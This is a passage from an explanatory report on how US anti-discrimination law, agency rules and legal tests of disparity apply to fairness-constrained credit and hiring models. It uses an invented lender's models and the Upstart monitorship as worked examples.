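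The textual argument is serious, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on ECOA. A lender that keeps M0 for its car loans faces little risk from federal agencies for now, but private claimants have five years to sue under ECOA. The Act shields lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. That may protect decisions made under the new rule, but not decisions the same model makes after a court or a later administration reverses the rule.

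The same lender has less freedom with mortgages, where disparate impact risk "remains very much alive" under the Fair Housing Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

### State law

Duties under state law do not depend on the federal agencies. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in lending, employment and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

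New Jersey has gone furthest in codifying the duty. Its Division on Civil Rights adopted a rule on 15 December 2025 that covers employment, housing, lending, contracting and businesses open to the public. According to Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*, the rule codifies existing state case law. The underlying statute also protects more groups than federal credit law does. Its protected characteristics include sexual orientation, gender identity and the source of lawful income used to pay rent or a mortgage (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a lender would have to measure disparities for more groups.

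For housing and mortgages, the rule has two steps where federal law has three (Mayer Brown, 2026). It omits the step in which a claimant proves that a less discriminatory alternative exists, and instead requires the business to prove that none does. The hypothetical lender therefore could not wait for a claimant to propose M2. It would have to show that its needs would not be met by M2 or any other model that a reasonable search would have found.

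The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on 3 September 2026 to block the rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says the rule lets claimants rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and does not require them to show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. It argues that the surest way for lenders to avoid liability is to make race-conscious choices, which it says federal law forbids, and that the rule violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero reported them.

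A lender could face conflicting state and federal demands. The FTC states that its policy does not override state law, but also that complying with state law will not necessarily protect a firm from FTC action. If the lender satisfied New Jersey by approving group B on easier terms, it could face a federal disparate treatment case over the same loans.

### What disparate treatment law forbids

In 1991 Congress amended Title VII to bar employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. State employment agencies had been converting scores on a federal aptitude test into percentiles within each racial group, so the same raw score gave different results depending on the applicant's race. Courts have yet to settle whether a hiring model's score is a "test" under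 this provision, though a model that ranks applicants serves much the same purpose.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned a less direct adjustment. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than other candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had acted on the racial pattern of the results without a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a suit. The Court left open whether even a strong basis would satisfy the Constitution.

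*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended most race-conscious university admissions. The Court objected that admissions are zero-sum, that the universities' racial categories were crude and that their programmes had no end point. The ruling interpreted the Constitution and the statute on federally funded programmes, not Title VII or ECOA, but DOJ applies the Court's reasoning to employment.

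The zero-sum objection fits some models better than others. An employer with ten vacancies that hires one more woman must hire one fewer man. The invented lender has no fixed number of loans, but some people in group A who would get loans under M3 may still be denied them under M4.

### Comparing, training and deciding

A firm can use data about people's groups at three points, and the legal risk rises from one to the next.

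The mildest use of group data is to compare finished models. The lender could train several models without such data, measure each one's gap and choose among them. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the law professor Pauline Kim argues that many such steps are not disparate treatment and need no special defence. She reasons that nobody is entitled to be judged by a particular flawed model, so a firm that fixes the flaw takes nothing from anyone. In *Ricci*, by contrast, New Haven discarded the results of an exam that firefighters had already taken. The majority in that case said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. On this view, the lender may choose M2 over M0 before using either, but its legal position would be weaker if it approved people under M0 and then withdrew their loans.

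Even comparison requires data that many lenders lack. Regulation B generally bars them from asking applicants about race, except for mortgages and a few other purposes, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The FTC now objects to that method as well, citing criticism of its "high error rates for racial minorities".

The second use is in training, where a penalty or constraint requires knowing each past applicant's group. The finished model doesn't use an applicant's group and gives the same answer to any two people with the same inputs, so supporters can call it neutral. Critics can reply that the firm chose the model's internal numbers for their effect on racial groups.

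The claim of neutrality also has a technical problem. In *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) constructed a hiring example in which a model trained this way did not have applicants' sex as an input but learned to favour long hair, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women. A credit model could similarly use postcodes to favour people who resemble group B, whether or not they belong to it.

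In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent, also a law professor, accepted that building race into a fairness constraint may need a legal defence, and found one in affirmative action law. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court had allowed some voluntary affirmative action programmes by employers. Bent concluded that both Title VII and the Constitution could permit race-aware design.

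That defence is weaker now. DOJ raises the argument that later rulings have undercut both cases, though only the Supreme Court can overrule them. The EEOC has also rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), since 6 July 2026 employers can no longer defend a programme by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

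The third use is to decide individual cases. Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the law does not forbid every use of race inside an algorithm. A model might use race to determine which other facts help predict outcomes for each group. For example, if years at the same address predicted repayment in group A but not in group B, the model could count them only for group A, and its forecasts would improve for both. Hellman's argument is more persuasive for this use than for giving everyone in a group a bonus. But a lender would still struggle to rely on it, because Regulation B bars creditors from considering race when they assess an application.

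### Whether impact liability forces race-based decisions

Executive Order 14281 says that disparate impact liability "all but requires" businesses to consider race and balance their results. The FTC explains this by arguing that nearly every practice affects some groups more than others, so every firm is exposed and only proportionate outcomes offer reliable protection. It quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group. Nobody had claimed the money. On this reasoning, the invented lender is exposed too, because even M5 leaves a gap of 2 points.

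A gap alone does not make a firm liable under federal law, however. A lender with an accurate model and no comparable alternative has a defence even if its approval rates are unequal. The Supreme Court considered the same danger in *Inclusive Communities* and responded with safeguards, but it kept disparate-impact liability. It added that housing authorities may pursue diversity by race-neutral means, even if they are aware of race when they do so.

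*Ricci* can support either side. The city lost, so firms know that discarding results to improve their racial balance is legally risky. DOJ replies that New Haven discriminated even though it had no strong reason to fear liability, which shows how strongly the doctrine pushes employers to discriminate. The case does show this for one city, but it is weak evidence about how most employers behave.

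DOJ goes further and says that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. It cites a 2026 voting rights ruling, *Louisiana v. Callais*, and Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case about admissions at a Virginia high school. The appeals court in that case had upheld a race-neutral policy that the school board adopted partly to increase diversity. If accepted in full, DOJ's claim would forbid choosing M2 for its smaller gap, even if M2 was trained without group data.

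But the same opinion says that refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact can support an inference of discrimination. Suppose a claimant offered an employer the equivalent of the retrained model described earlier, which matched M0's accuracy and had a 14-point gap. The employer would risk liability by refusing it, and its obvious reason for accepting would be the smaller gap. DOJ's reading of Title VII is therefore consistent only if firms may sometimes consider disparity when choosing between models.

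Machine learning also gives firms an option that New Haven did not have, which is to look for a less disparate model with about the same accuracy. Islam and colleagues and Hays and colleagues both found such models, so a firm can often reduce its exposure without a quota. The agencies' argument is stronger against rules like New Jersey's, if the Mortgage Bankers Association describes them correctly. A lender that must defend gaps of any size and prove that no better model exists has a strong incentive to shrink the measured gap however it can.

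### What each kind of parameter risks

| Method | Where group data enter | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among finished models | Comparison | A claim that the firm's motive was racial |
| Penalty weight (λ) | Training | The same claim, with λ as evidence of the motive |
| Tolerance (ε) | Training | The same claim, and the tolerance may look like a quota |
| Group-specific cut-offs | Each decision | Disparate treatment on its face |

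The safest course is to retrain the model many times and keep a version that matches the baseline's accuracy with less disparity. The retrained model with the 14-point gap is easier to defend than any of M1 to M5, because the lender can point to its accuracy when justifying it to a federal agency and can show New Jersey that it searched for a less disparate model.

A penalty is harder to justify as λ rises. At low values the lender may have a business reason for it, since a mild penalty sometimes improves accuracy. Moving from M2 to M3 improves only group B's approval rate, so the lender has no such reason for it, and anyone who sues over the choice has strong evidence of the lender's motive. That motive would be acceptable in some cases under New Jersey's rule, under which an interest in "increasing access" for underserved groups can justify a practice. DOJ, however, says racial diversity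 can never be a business necessity under Title VII.

A tolerance adds a written target, which makes it easy both to explain and to attack. DOJ describes adjusting a workforce until it reaches a racial target as "the hallmark of a quota", and a constrained training program similarly adjusts the model until the disparity falls within the tolerance. Courts might distinguish a ceiling on disparity from a quota, since the ceiling doesn't require the lender to approve a set number of people. Zafar and colleagues' reversed version carries less of this risk because it puts the written limit on lost performance, although it still minimises disparity.

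Group-specific cut-offs are the most open to legal challenge. Under Sakata and Fukuchi's thresholds of 52.5% for group A and 40% for group B, an applicant with a 45% chance of repaying would be refused a loan in group A but approved in group B. If the groups are racial, a lender would have almost no defence under ECOA, and an employer that set different test-score cut-offs by race would break the 1991 ban. ECOA lets lenders run special purpose credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. However, National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the CFPB's new rule bars for-profit companies from basing these programmes on race, colour, national origin or sex.

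Public bodies must also satisfy the Constitution, which permits racial classifications only for a compelling reason and by narrowly tailored means. This limits how US agencies can use Rodolfa and colleagues' group-specific thresholds, which differed by race in Johnson County.

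## Turning legal tests of disparity into a tolerance

A firm that uses a tolerance must set its value, and many firms take that value from a legal test of disparity. Courts, agencies and consultants use these tests to decide when a difference between groups needs an explanation. None of the tests defines how much disparity is lawful, and the invented lender would choose a different model under each of the three most common ones.

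### The four-fifths rule

In *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, the testing consultant Dan Biddle traces the 80% figure to a committee that advised California's fair employment agency in the early 1970s. Some members wanted 70% and others 90%. Four federal agencies adopted the figure in 1978, when they replaced two conflicting sets of federal guidelines on hiring tests with the Uniform Guidelines. Their notice, the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, calls the rule a "practical device" for keeping enforcement agencies focused on serious discrepancies and says it is not a legal definition of discrimination.

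The rule itself, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information on impact* (2010), compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. Agencies will generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not do so above that line. (The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines with effect from January 2027, according to National Law Review.)

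*Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (EEOC, 1979) gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 45% of American Indians, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 51% of Black applicants. The ratios to the white rate are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, and only the first indicates adverse impact. These hiring rates happen to match the lender's approval rates under M1, M2 and M3. The Guidelines cover employment, not credit, but a lender that borrowed the rule would choose M2, the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.80.

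An employer whose ratio is below 0.80 has two options under the Guidelines. It can change the procedure until the adverse impact disappears, or it can validate the procedure, which usually means showing that the procedure relates to job performance. Validation takes a lot of work. For studies that compare test scores with later job performance, the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 items of documentation that the Guidelines label essential. An employer might therefore aim for 0.80 even if it believed it could justify a lower ratio.

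The Guidelines also list exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.80 can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The EEOC document gives the example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record. If this policy excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants, the pass rates are 90% and 96% and the ratio is 0.94. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded, and the agencies would find adverse impact. The agencies also wanted to be able to scrutinize an employer that has a good ratio because its reputation has discouraged people from applying.

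A ratio below 0.80 may be excusable if the numbers are very small, or if a recruitment campaign has made one group's applicants unusual. Suppose an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would give Black applicants the higher rate. The invented lender could not use the small-numbers exception, because even under M5 it would have to move 33 approvals from group A to group B before group B had the higher rate.

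### Two standard deviations

Some employers and testing professionals wanted the agencies to use a test of statistical significance instead of a fixed ratio. The agencies refused because most employers make too few selections for such a test to detect even a large real difference. If the lender had only 100 test applicants, for instance, M0's 18-point gap would not be statistically significant.

Courts nevertheless use significance tests widely. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court considered a Texas county that had summoned 870 people for grand jury service over 11 years. Mexican Americans made up 79% of the population, so a random draw would have summoned about 688 of them, but the county summoned 339. The Court calculated that this was about 29 standard deviations below the expected number, and remarked in a footnote that a difference of more than "two or three standard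 deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Lower courts adopted the figure of two, which corresponds to roughly a 5% chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the groups' true rates were equal.

For a difference between two groups' selection rates, the calculation is

z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

where p_A and p_B are the groups' rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the rate for everyone together. Under M2, p is 57.6% and the denominator is about 1.24 percentage points, so the 12-point gap is 9.7 standard deviations. M3's gap is 7.3 standard deviations, M4's is 4.9 and M5's is 1.6. Only M5 passes.

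The test is a poor way to choose ε because the gap it allows depends on the amount of data, as in Plečko and Bareinboim's search. The limit is about 2.4 points with the lender's 10,000 applicants, but with 100,000 it would be about 0.8 points and none of the six models would pass.

### Practical significance

A second test, of practical significance, measures whether a disparity is large enough to matter. Consultants who test lending models often use an adverse impact ratio of 0.90 as the threshold, which would lead the invented lender to choose M4. This threshold is a convention, and Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) notes that lending regulators had not prescribed a precise method for testing credit models.

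Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a claimant has to show practical significance. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the court in New York discounted a statistically significant difference in exam results, partly because it would not have been significant if two more Black candidates had passed. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the court in Boston considered a drug test that nearly all police officers passed. The ratio of Black to white pass rates was close to 0.99, far above either benchmark, but the difference was statistically significant. The court held that statistical significance was enough to show a disparity and declined to require practical significance as well.

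Under the Boston court's approach, a large lender would have to explain a disparity for every one of the six models except M5. The New York court's reasoning would not clearly excuse M4 either, because its gap would stay statistically significant unless the lender approved about 70 more people in group B.

| Test | Requirement | Largest gap allowed | Model selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Ratio of at least 0.80 | 12 points | M2 |
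| Fair lending convention | Ratio of at least 0.90 | 6 points | M4 |
| Two standard deviations | Difference could be chance | 2.4 points | M5 |

Moving from M2 to M5 adds 410 wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants, so the choice of test matters more to the lender than most technical choices in training.

### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must calculate the ratios within the year before the tool is used, and the employer must post a summary online. An employer that published a ratio of 0.60 would comply with the local law, though the figure could help a claimant under other discrimination laws.

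The audit must compare combinations of sex and race as well as each one separately. The federal Guidelines do not require comparing combinations, because the agencies thought that a procedure with no adverse impact by sex or by race was unlikely to have one on a subgroup. Such a procedure can still have an adverse impact on a subgroup, however. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four groups and hires 70 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 70 Black women. Men and women each have a hiring rate of 60%, as do white and Black applicants, so both ratios are 1.00. But the hiring rate for Black men and white women is only 0.71 times the rate for white men and Black women.

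If a tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a disparity at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose both groups' scores follow a bell curve, group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower, and 80% of applicants are in group A. The ratio of group B's share to group A's is about 0.85 at the median. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, the ratio falls to about 0.70.

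Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing report does not prove a violation.

### Converting a ratio into a gap

Many training programs ask for a difference between groups, while the legal benchmarks are mostly ratios. If r is the required ratio and p_A is the higher group's selection rate, the tolerance is

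ε = (1 − r) × p_A

| Selection rate in group A | Tolerance for a ratio of 0.80 | Tolerance for a ratio of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 points | 9 points |
| 60% | 12 points | 6 points |
| 30% | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10% | 2 points | 1 point |

A firm that approves most applicants can therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule with a very large gap between groups, while an employer with many applicants for each vacancy is allowed only a very small one. If an employer that hires 10% of group A copied a lender's tolerance of 12 percentage points, it could hire nobody from group B and still be within the tolerance.

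The tolerance is also correct only while group A's rate stays the same. If the lender tightened its standards so that it approved 50% of group A and 38% of group B, the gap would still be 12 points but the ratio would fall to 0.76. Training itself can change group A's rate, since some methods close the gap by refusing more people in the better-off group. A safer approach is to give the program the ratio directly. Khatti and colleagues write it as two limits:

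δ × p_A ≤ p_B and δ × p_B ≤ p_A

With δ at 0.8, the first limit protects group B, and the second protects group A if the correction goes too far. If a program accepts only a difference, the user has to check how the program defines it. AIF360 measures the difference from the overall approval rate, so the lender's 12-point difference became 9.6 points.

### When software treats the benchmark as the law

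Watkins, McKenna and Chen argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) that computer scientists have named one part of a legal process after the whole. Researchers turned the four-fifths rule into a "disparate impact" metric, which the developers of popular fairness toolkits then built into their software. A user who sees a ratio of 0.80 marked as acceptable may conclude that the model is lawful.

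That conclusion can be wrong in either direction. The lender might be able to justify M0 even though it fails the metric, and could lose a claim over M2, which passes, if it had refused a less discriminatory alternative. In 1979 the agencies said that their rule would not tolerate "up to 20% discrimination", and that it supports only an initial inference and a request for more information.

The habit persists in recent research. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-fifths rule as the standard criterion for disparate impact and uses 0.8 as its own limit. Its method is for conformal prediction, in which a model returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The ratio therefore compares how often "approve" appears in each group's sets, even though a set that contains both "approve"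 and "refuse" is not an approval. For example, "approve" might appear in the sets of 95% of group A and 85% of group B, a ratio of 0.89. A lender that approved only people whose set contained nothing else might approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.67. The method may be useful for other reasons, but 0.8 has no legal meaning as a limit on how often "approve" appears in the sets.

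The best reply to this criticism is the agencies' own defence of the rule, which was that people make many everyday decisions without testing for statistical significance and that employers needed a measure that was easy to apply. With a crude benchmark, a developer will at least notice that M0's ratio is 0.70, which they may otherwise never calculate.

This is a good argument for using 0.80 to decide which models to investigate. It is a less convincing argument for training a model to reach 0.80, because narrowing the gap usually lowers accuracy. A program with that target tends to stop at 0.80 even if a small further loss of accuracy would narrow the gap considerably. The firm also can no longer use the benchmark as a warning, because every model it trains will have about the same ratio.

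### A margin for sampling error

M2's ratio is exactly 0.80 on the lender's test applicants, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty in a ratio is to work with its logarithm, whose standard error is

s = √[(1 − p_B)/(n_B × p_B) + (1 − p_A)/(n_A × p_A)]

For M2 this is √(0.52/960 + 0.40/4,800), or 0.025. Multiplying and dividing 0.80 by e^(1.96 × 0.025) gives a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.84. The true ratio is about as likely to be below 0.80 as above it.

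A lender that wants 95% confidence that its ratio is at least 0.80 needs only the lower end of a one-sided interval, which is the measured ratio multiplied by e^(−1.645s). The last column below assumes a tenth of the data, with 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B.

| Model | Measured ratio | Lower limit, 10,000 applicants | Lower limit, 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
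| M3 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| M4 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| M5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

With 10,000 applicants the lender needs M3, and with 1,000 it needs M4, which only just qualifies. The lender should therefore enter a tolerance of about 10 points in the first case and 6 in the second, instead of 12. The margin adds 60 wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants with the larger sample and 170 with the smaller.

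The lender can shrink the margin by collecting more test cases, especially from group B, which accounts for most of the uncertainty. Doubling the number of group B applicants in the test data would cut M2's standard error by a quarter, while doubling group A's would cut it by 3%. The margin is wider when few applicants are approved. If the lender approved 10% of group A and 8% of group B, the ratio would still be 0.80, but even with 10,000 applicants the 95% interval would run from about 0.68 to 0.94.

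With a margin of this kind, a firm with little data has to aim for a smaller gap because it cannot show that a larger one is acceptable. The two-standard-deviation test creates the opposite incentive, as it lets such a firm keep a large gap that nobody can show is real. The Guidelines don't require a margin, and their exception for small numbers favours the employer. But a lender that has promised its board or a regulator a ratio of 0.80 has a good reason to include one, since with M2 it would miss that ratio about half the time.

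### Why limits met in training fail on new data

The margin above assumes that the lender tests the finished model on applicants whose data were not used to build it. A gap measured on the training data is less reliable, even if the program reports meeting the limit.

Part of the error arises because the program replaces yes-or-no decisions with a smooth stand-in. Khatti and colleagues show that a stand-in that runs from 0 to 1 can keep this error small if no applicant's value is close to the middle. If every value is within 0.02 of 0 or 1, limiting the gap measured with the stand-in to 10 points keeps the gap in actual decisions to about 12 points. This bound applies only to the applicants in the training data.

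The rest of the error comes from the training sample. Because reducing the gap usually lowers accuracy, the most accurate model within a limit tends to have a gap right at that limit. Even an unbiased measurement of the gap would then exceed the limit on about half of all new samples. Training makes this worse because it compares many possible models and favours those whose gaps happen to be small in the training sample.

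Fan and colleagues conclude that exact equality in the population can hardly be achieved from a finite sample, so they aim to keep the disparity within a tolerance with high probability. Their method adjusts the approval thresholds of an ordinary model. It uses the ranking of applicants' scores, so it needs no assumption about their distribution. The principle is easiest to see in their other limit, which caps the share of defaulters who get loans. Suppose a lender wants 95% confidence that it approves no more than 5% of defaulters. If it has the scores of 59 past defaulters not used in training, it can set the threshold at the highest of them. The chance that more than 5% of all defaulters would score above that threshold is 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%. With 58 defaulters the chance is 5.1%, so even the highest score is too low a threshold.

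Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) proposed a more general approach, which they named "Seldonian", in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The user states a limit and the acceptable risk of breaking it. The algorithm uses part of the data to find a promising model and the rest for a safety test, in which it calculates a high-confidence bound on the model's behaviour. If the model fails, the algorithm reports that it found no solution instead of returning a model. For the invented lender, with a limit of 0.80 and a 5% risk, M2 would fail the safety test and M3 would pass.

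Vadlamani and colleagues give a range for each group's rate that is 1/(n + 1) wide, which is 0.05 percentage points for a group of 2,000. However, their guarantee holds only on average over all the samples a user might have drawn. In any one sample of 2,000, an estimate of a rate near 50% is typically off by about 1.1 points, more than 20 times the width of that range. A user who wants confidence in one particular model needs a bound like those in the table of lower limits.

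Even a sound bound can fail under repeated testing. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-hacking*, describe how a firm can, deliberately or not, try many models and report the one that looks least discriminatory on a particular sample. They named the practice after p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and publish the one that appears significant. Suppose the lender trained 100 versions of M2, all with a true ratio of 0.80. The standard error of each measured ratio is about 0.02, so if the errors were independent, the best version's expected measured ratio would be about 0.85, and it would look like M3. In practice the lender would test every version on the same applicants, so the errors would be more alike and the bias smaller, but still upward.

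The simplest protection is to choose one model and then measure it once on unused data. If the lender wants to test several models on the same data, it can fix the order in advance, starting with the least disparate, and stop at the first failure. M5, M4 and M3 would pass and M2 would fail, so the lender would use M3. The risk of approving a model whose true ratio is below 0.80 stays at 5%, because the lender can make that mistake only if the first such model in the sequence passes by chance. Starting with M0 and accepting the first model to pass would not give the same protection, because each unsuitable model tested would add another chance of a wrong approval.

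All these methods assume that future applicants resemble past ones. If a recession or a new advertising campaign changes who applies, the lender has to measure the ratio again.

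## How much accuracy US law expects a firm to give up

A lender can show that M0 predicts repayment and still lose a disparate impact case if a claimant proposes a less discriminatory alternative that meets the lender's needs. M1 to M5 are less disparate than M0 but less accurate. No court or agency has set a figure for how much worse an alternative can perform before the lender may refuse it. They have used a series of phrases instead, and in the best-documented attempt to apply those phrases to a real lending model, the parties could not agree on what the phrases required.

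### The competing wordings

The strictest wording requires an alternative to be "equally effective". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor used it in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), an employment case, in a part of her opinion that only three other justices joined. She added that cost helped determine whether an alternative was equally effective. A majority of the Supreme Court adopted her wording in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* on 5 June 1989. Congress responded in 1991 by telling courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989. But Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, point out that the Court had not defined an acceptable alternative by that date. They read the 1991 Act to mean, at a minimum, that an alternative need not perform identically and that an employer might have to bear some cost.

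Some courts still use the phrase, though not always literally. In 1999 a federal court in Pennsylvania took it to mean "equivalent, comparable, or commensurate, rather than identical". An appeals court reversed that decision on other grounds.

Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer with two "substantially equally valid" procedures should use the one with less adverse impact. The federal appeals court in Chicago has used almost the same words.

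HUD chose a looser phrase for housing in 2013. Under its regulation, a lender or landlord can be liable if its interests "could be served by another practice that has a less discriminatory effect". HUD rejected the phrase "equally effective", partly because the Fair Housing Act covers many practices whose results are hard to quantify. In 2020 it tried to require that the alternative be equally effective and not cost materially more, but a court blocked the change, and HUD restored the original wording in 2023. The Supreme Court used similarly open language in *Inclusive Communities*, requiring only that an alternative serve the defendant's "legitimate needs".

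For other credit, the test in the official commentary on Regulation B used to be whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate in their impact". "As well" suggests that the lender need not accept any loss of accuracy, but "reasonably" suggests that it must accept a small one.

| Wording | Origin | Position in late 2026 | Alternatives to M0 it could cover |
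|---|---|---|---|
| "Equally effective" | *Watson* and *Wards Cove* | Some courts still use it | Models with at most 1,600 wrong decisions, or M1 on a looser reading |
| "Substantially equally valid" | Uniform Guidelines | The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines | M1, perhaps M2 |
| "Reasonably be achieved as well" | Regulation B commentary | The CFPB has removed it | M1, arguably M2 |
| "Could be served by another practice" | HUD's 2013 regulation | HUD has proposed removing it | M1 to M3, perhaps M4 |

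The last column is only an interpretation of the standards' wording. In 2022 Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, knew of no court that had applied any of these standards to a comparable set of models.

Agencies have come closer to an answer when describing particular cases. In 2021 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, considered an underwriting model with a factor that sharply lowered acceptance rates for Black borrowers. The agency wrote that continuing to use the factor would be a violation if it improved the model's predictions only marginally. M0's advantage of 0.1 percentage points over M1 looks marginal, unlike its advantage of 2.1 points over M4, but the agency did not say how large an improvement must be to count as more than marginal.

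Courts also disagree about whether cost can justify keeping a practice. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), an appeals court held that avoiding the expense of changing an employment practice does not justify an unlawful one. Other courts have rejected alternatives because they cost too much, especially where it was unclear that they would narrow the gap. The CFPB sought substantial concessions in its settlements with the finance arms of Honda in 2015 and Toyota in 2016. It objected to letting car dealers add their own markup to interest rates and listed three alternative policies, each of which would have reduced the lenders' revenue. However, these settlements show only what the agency demanded, which may differ from what a court would have ordered.

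The most useful principle may come from a 1971 decision, in which the EEOC wrote that the expense an employer must reasonably bear rises "in direct proportion to the extent of the impact". On the trade-off curve, this is an exchange rate between cost and disparity, though the EEOC gave no number for it. It would require a lender with M0's 18-point gap to bear more expense than one with M4's 6-point gap.

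### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, a Californian company, runs an online platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors. Its model considers applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for loans than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the findings. That December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation, to have Relman Colfax test the model as a neutral monitor. The agreement was to last two years from the monitor's first report, published in April 2021, but the final report did not appear until March 2024.

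Before the testing began, Upstart changed the model to group colleges by graduates' incomes instead of students' average admission-test scores. It also adjusted those incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as the rest. The monitor tested only the revised model and did not measure the effect of these changes.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, estimated applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. It would look for alternatives only if a disparity was statistically significant and the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90. In early 2021, only Black applicants' approval rates met both conditions, and later data from 2021 and 2022 gave the same result. The public reports do not give the ratio. The monitor also recorded pricing disparities for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but all were below its threshold for practical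 significance. The Student Borrower Protection Center's press release *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), however, stated that the monitor had found no pricing disparities.

The monitor stressed that a disparity did not prove a violation and that it was not unusual for credit models to show a disparity for at least one group. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quotes Upstart's reply that the approval gap is "an industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of racial inequity.

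To search for alternatives, the monitor built a copy of Upstart's core model, which predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early. It removed different combinations of inputs, retuned the hyperparameters, retrained the model each time and measured accuracy and disparity. Promising versions were then retrained on Upstart's own system. Black and colleagues write that the monitor tried every possible subset of the inputs, but Relman Colfax describes a "tailored search". The second account is more plausible, since even 50 inputs have about a quadrillion subsets.

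The monitor would recommend an alternative only if it met five conditions:

- It did not perform meaningfully worse than the baseline model.
- It passed reasonable versions of the checks that lenders apply to any new model.
- It created no new significant disparity. If the ratio for Hispanic applicants fell from 0.91 to below 0.90, the monitor would reject the model however much it helped Black applicants.
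- It did not significantly worsen a disparity that was already below 0.90 for another group.
- It did not become meaningfully less accurate for another group.

The 0.90 threshold makes these conditions easier to meet. In one of the monitor's examples, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers it for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a threshold, the slight loss for women could rule the model out. If several models qualified, the monitor might choose the one that most reduced the shortfall. The shortfall is the number of extra people who would be approved if the disadvantaged group had the comparison group's approval rate. For the invented lender, it is 360 people under M0 and 240 under M2.

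### What the monitor found

The monitor had to set a limit on how much worse an alternative model could perform than the baseline. Upstart measures performance with a confidential error score that covers both default and early repayment, and a lower score is better. The monitor divided the data into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The average score had a standard error of 10 points, so the monitor decided to accept any alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points above the baseline's. A range of one standard error either way is a 68% interval. The monitor considered using the 95% interval, which would have allowed 20 points, but thought it harder to defend because the alternative's own performance was also uncertain.

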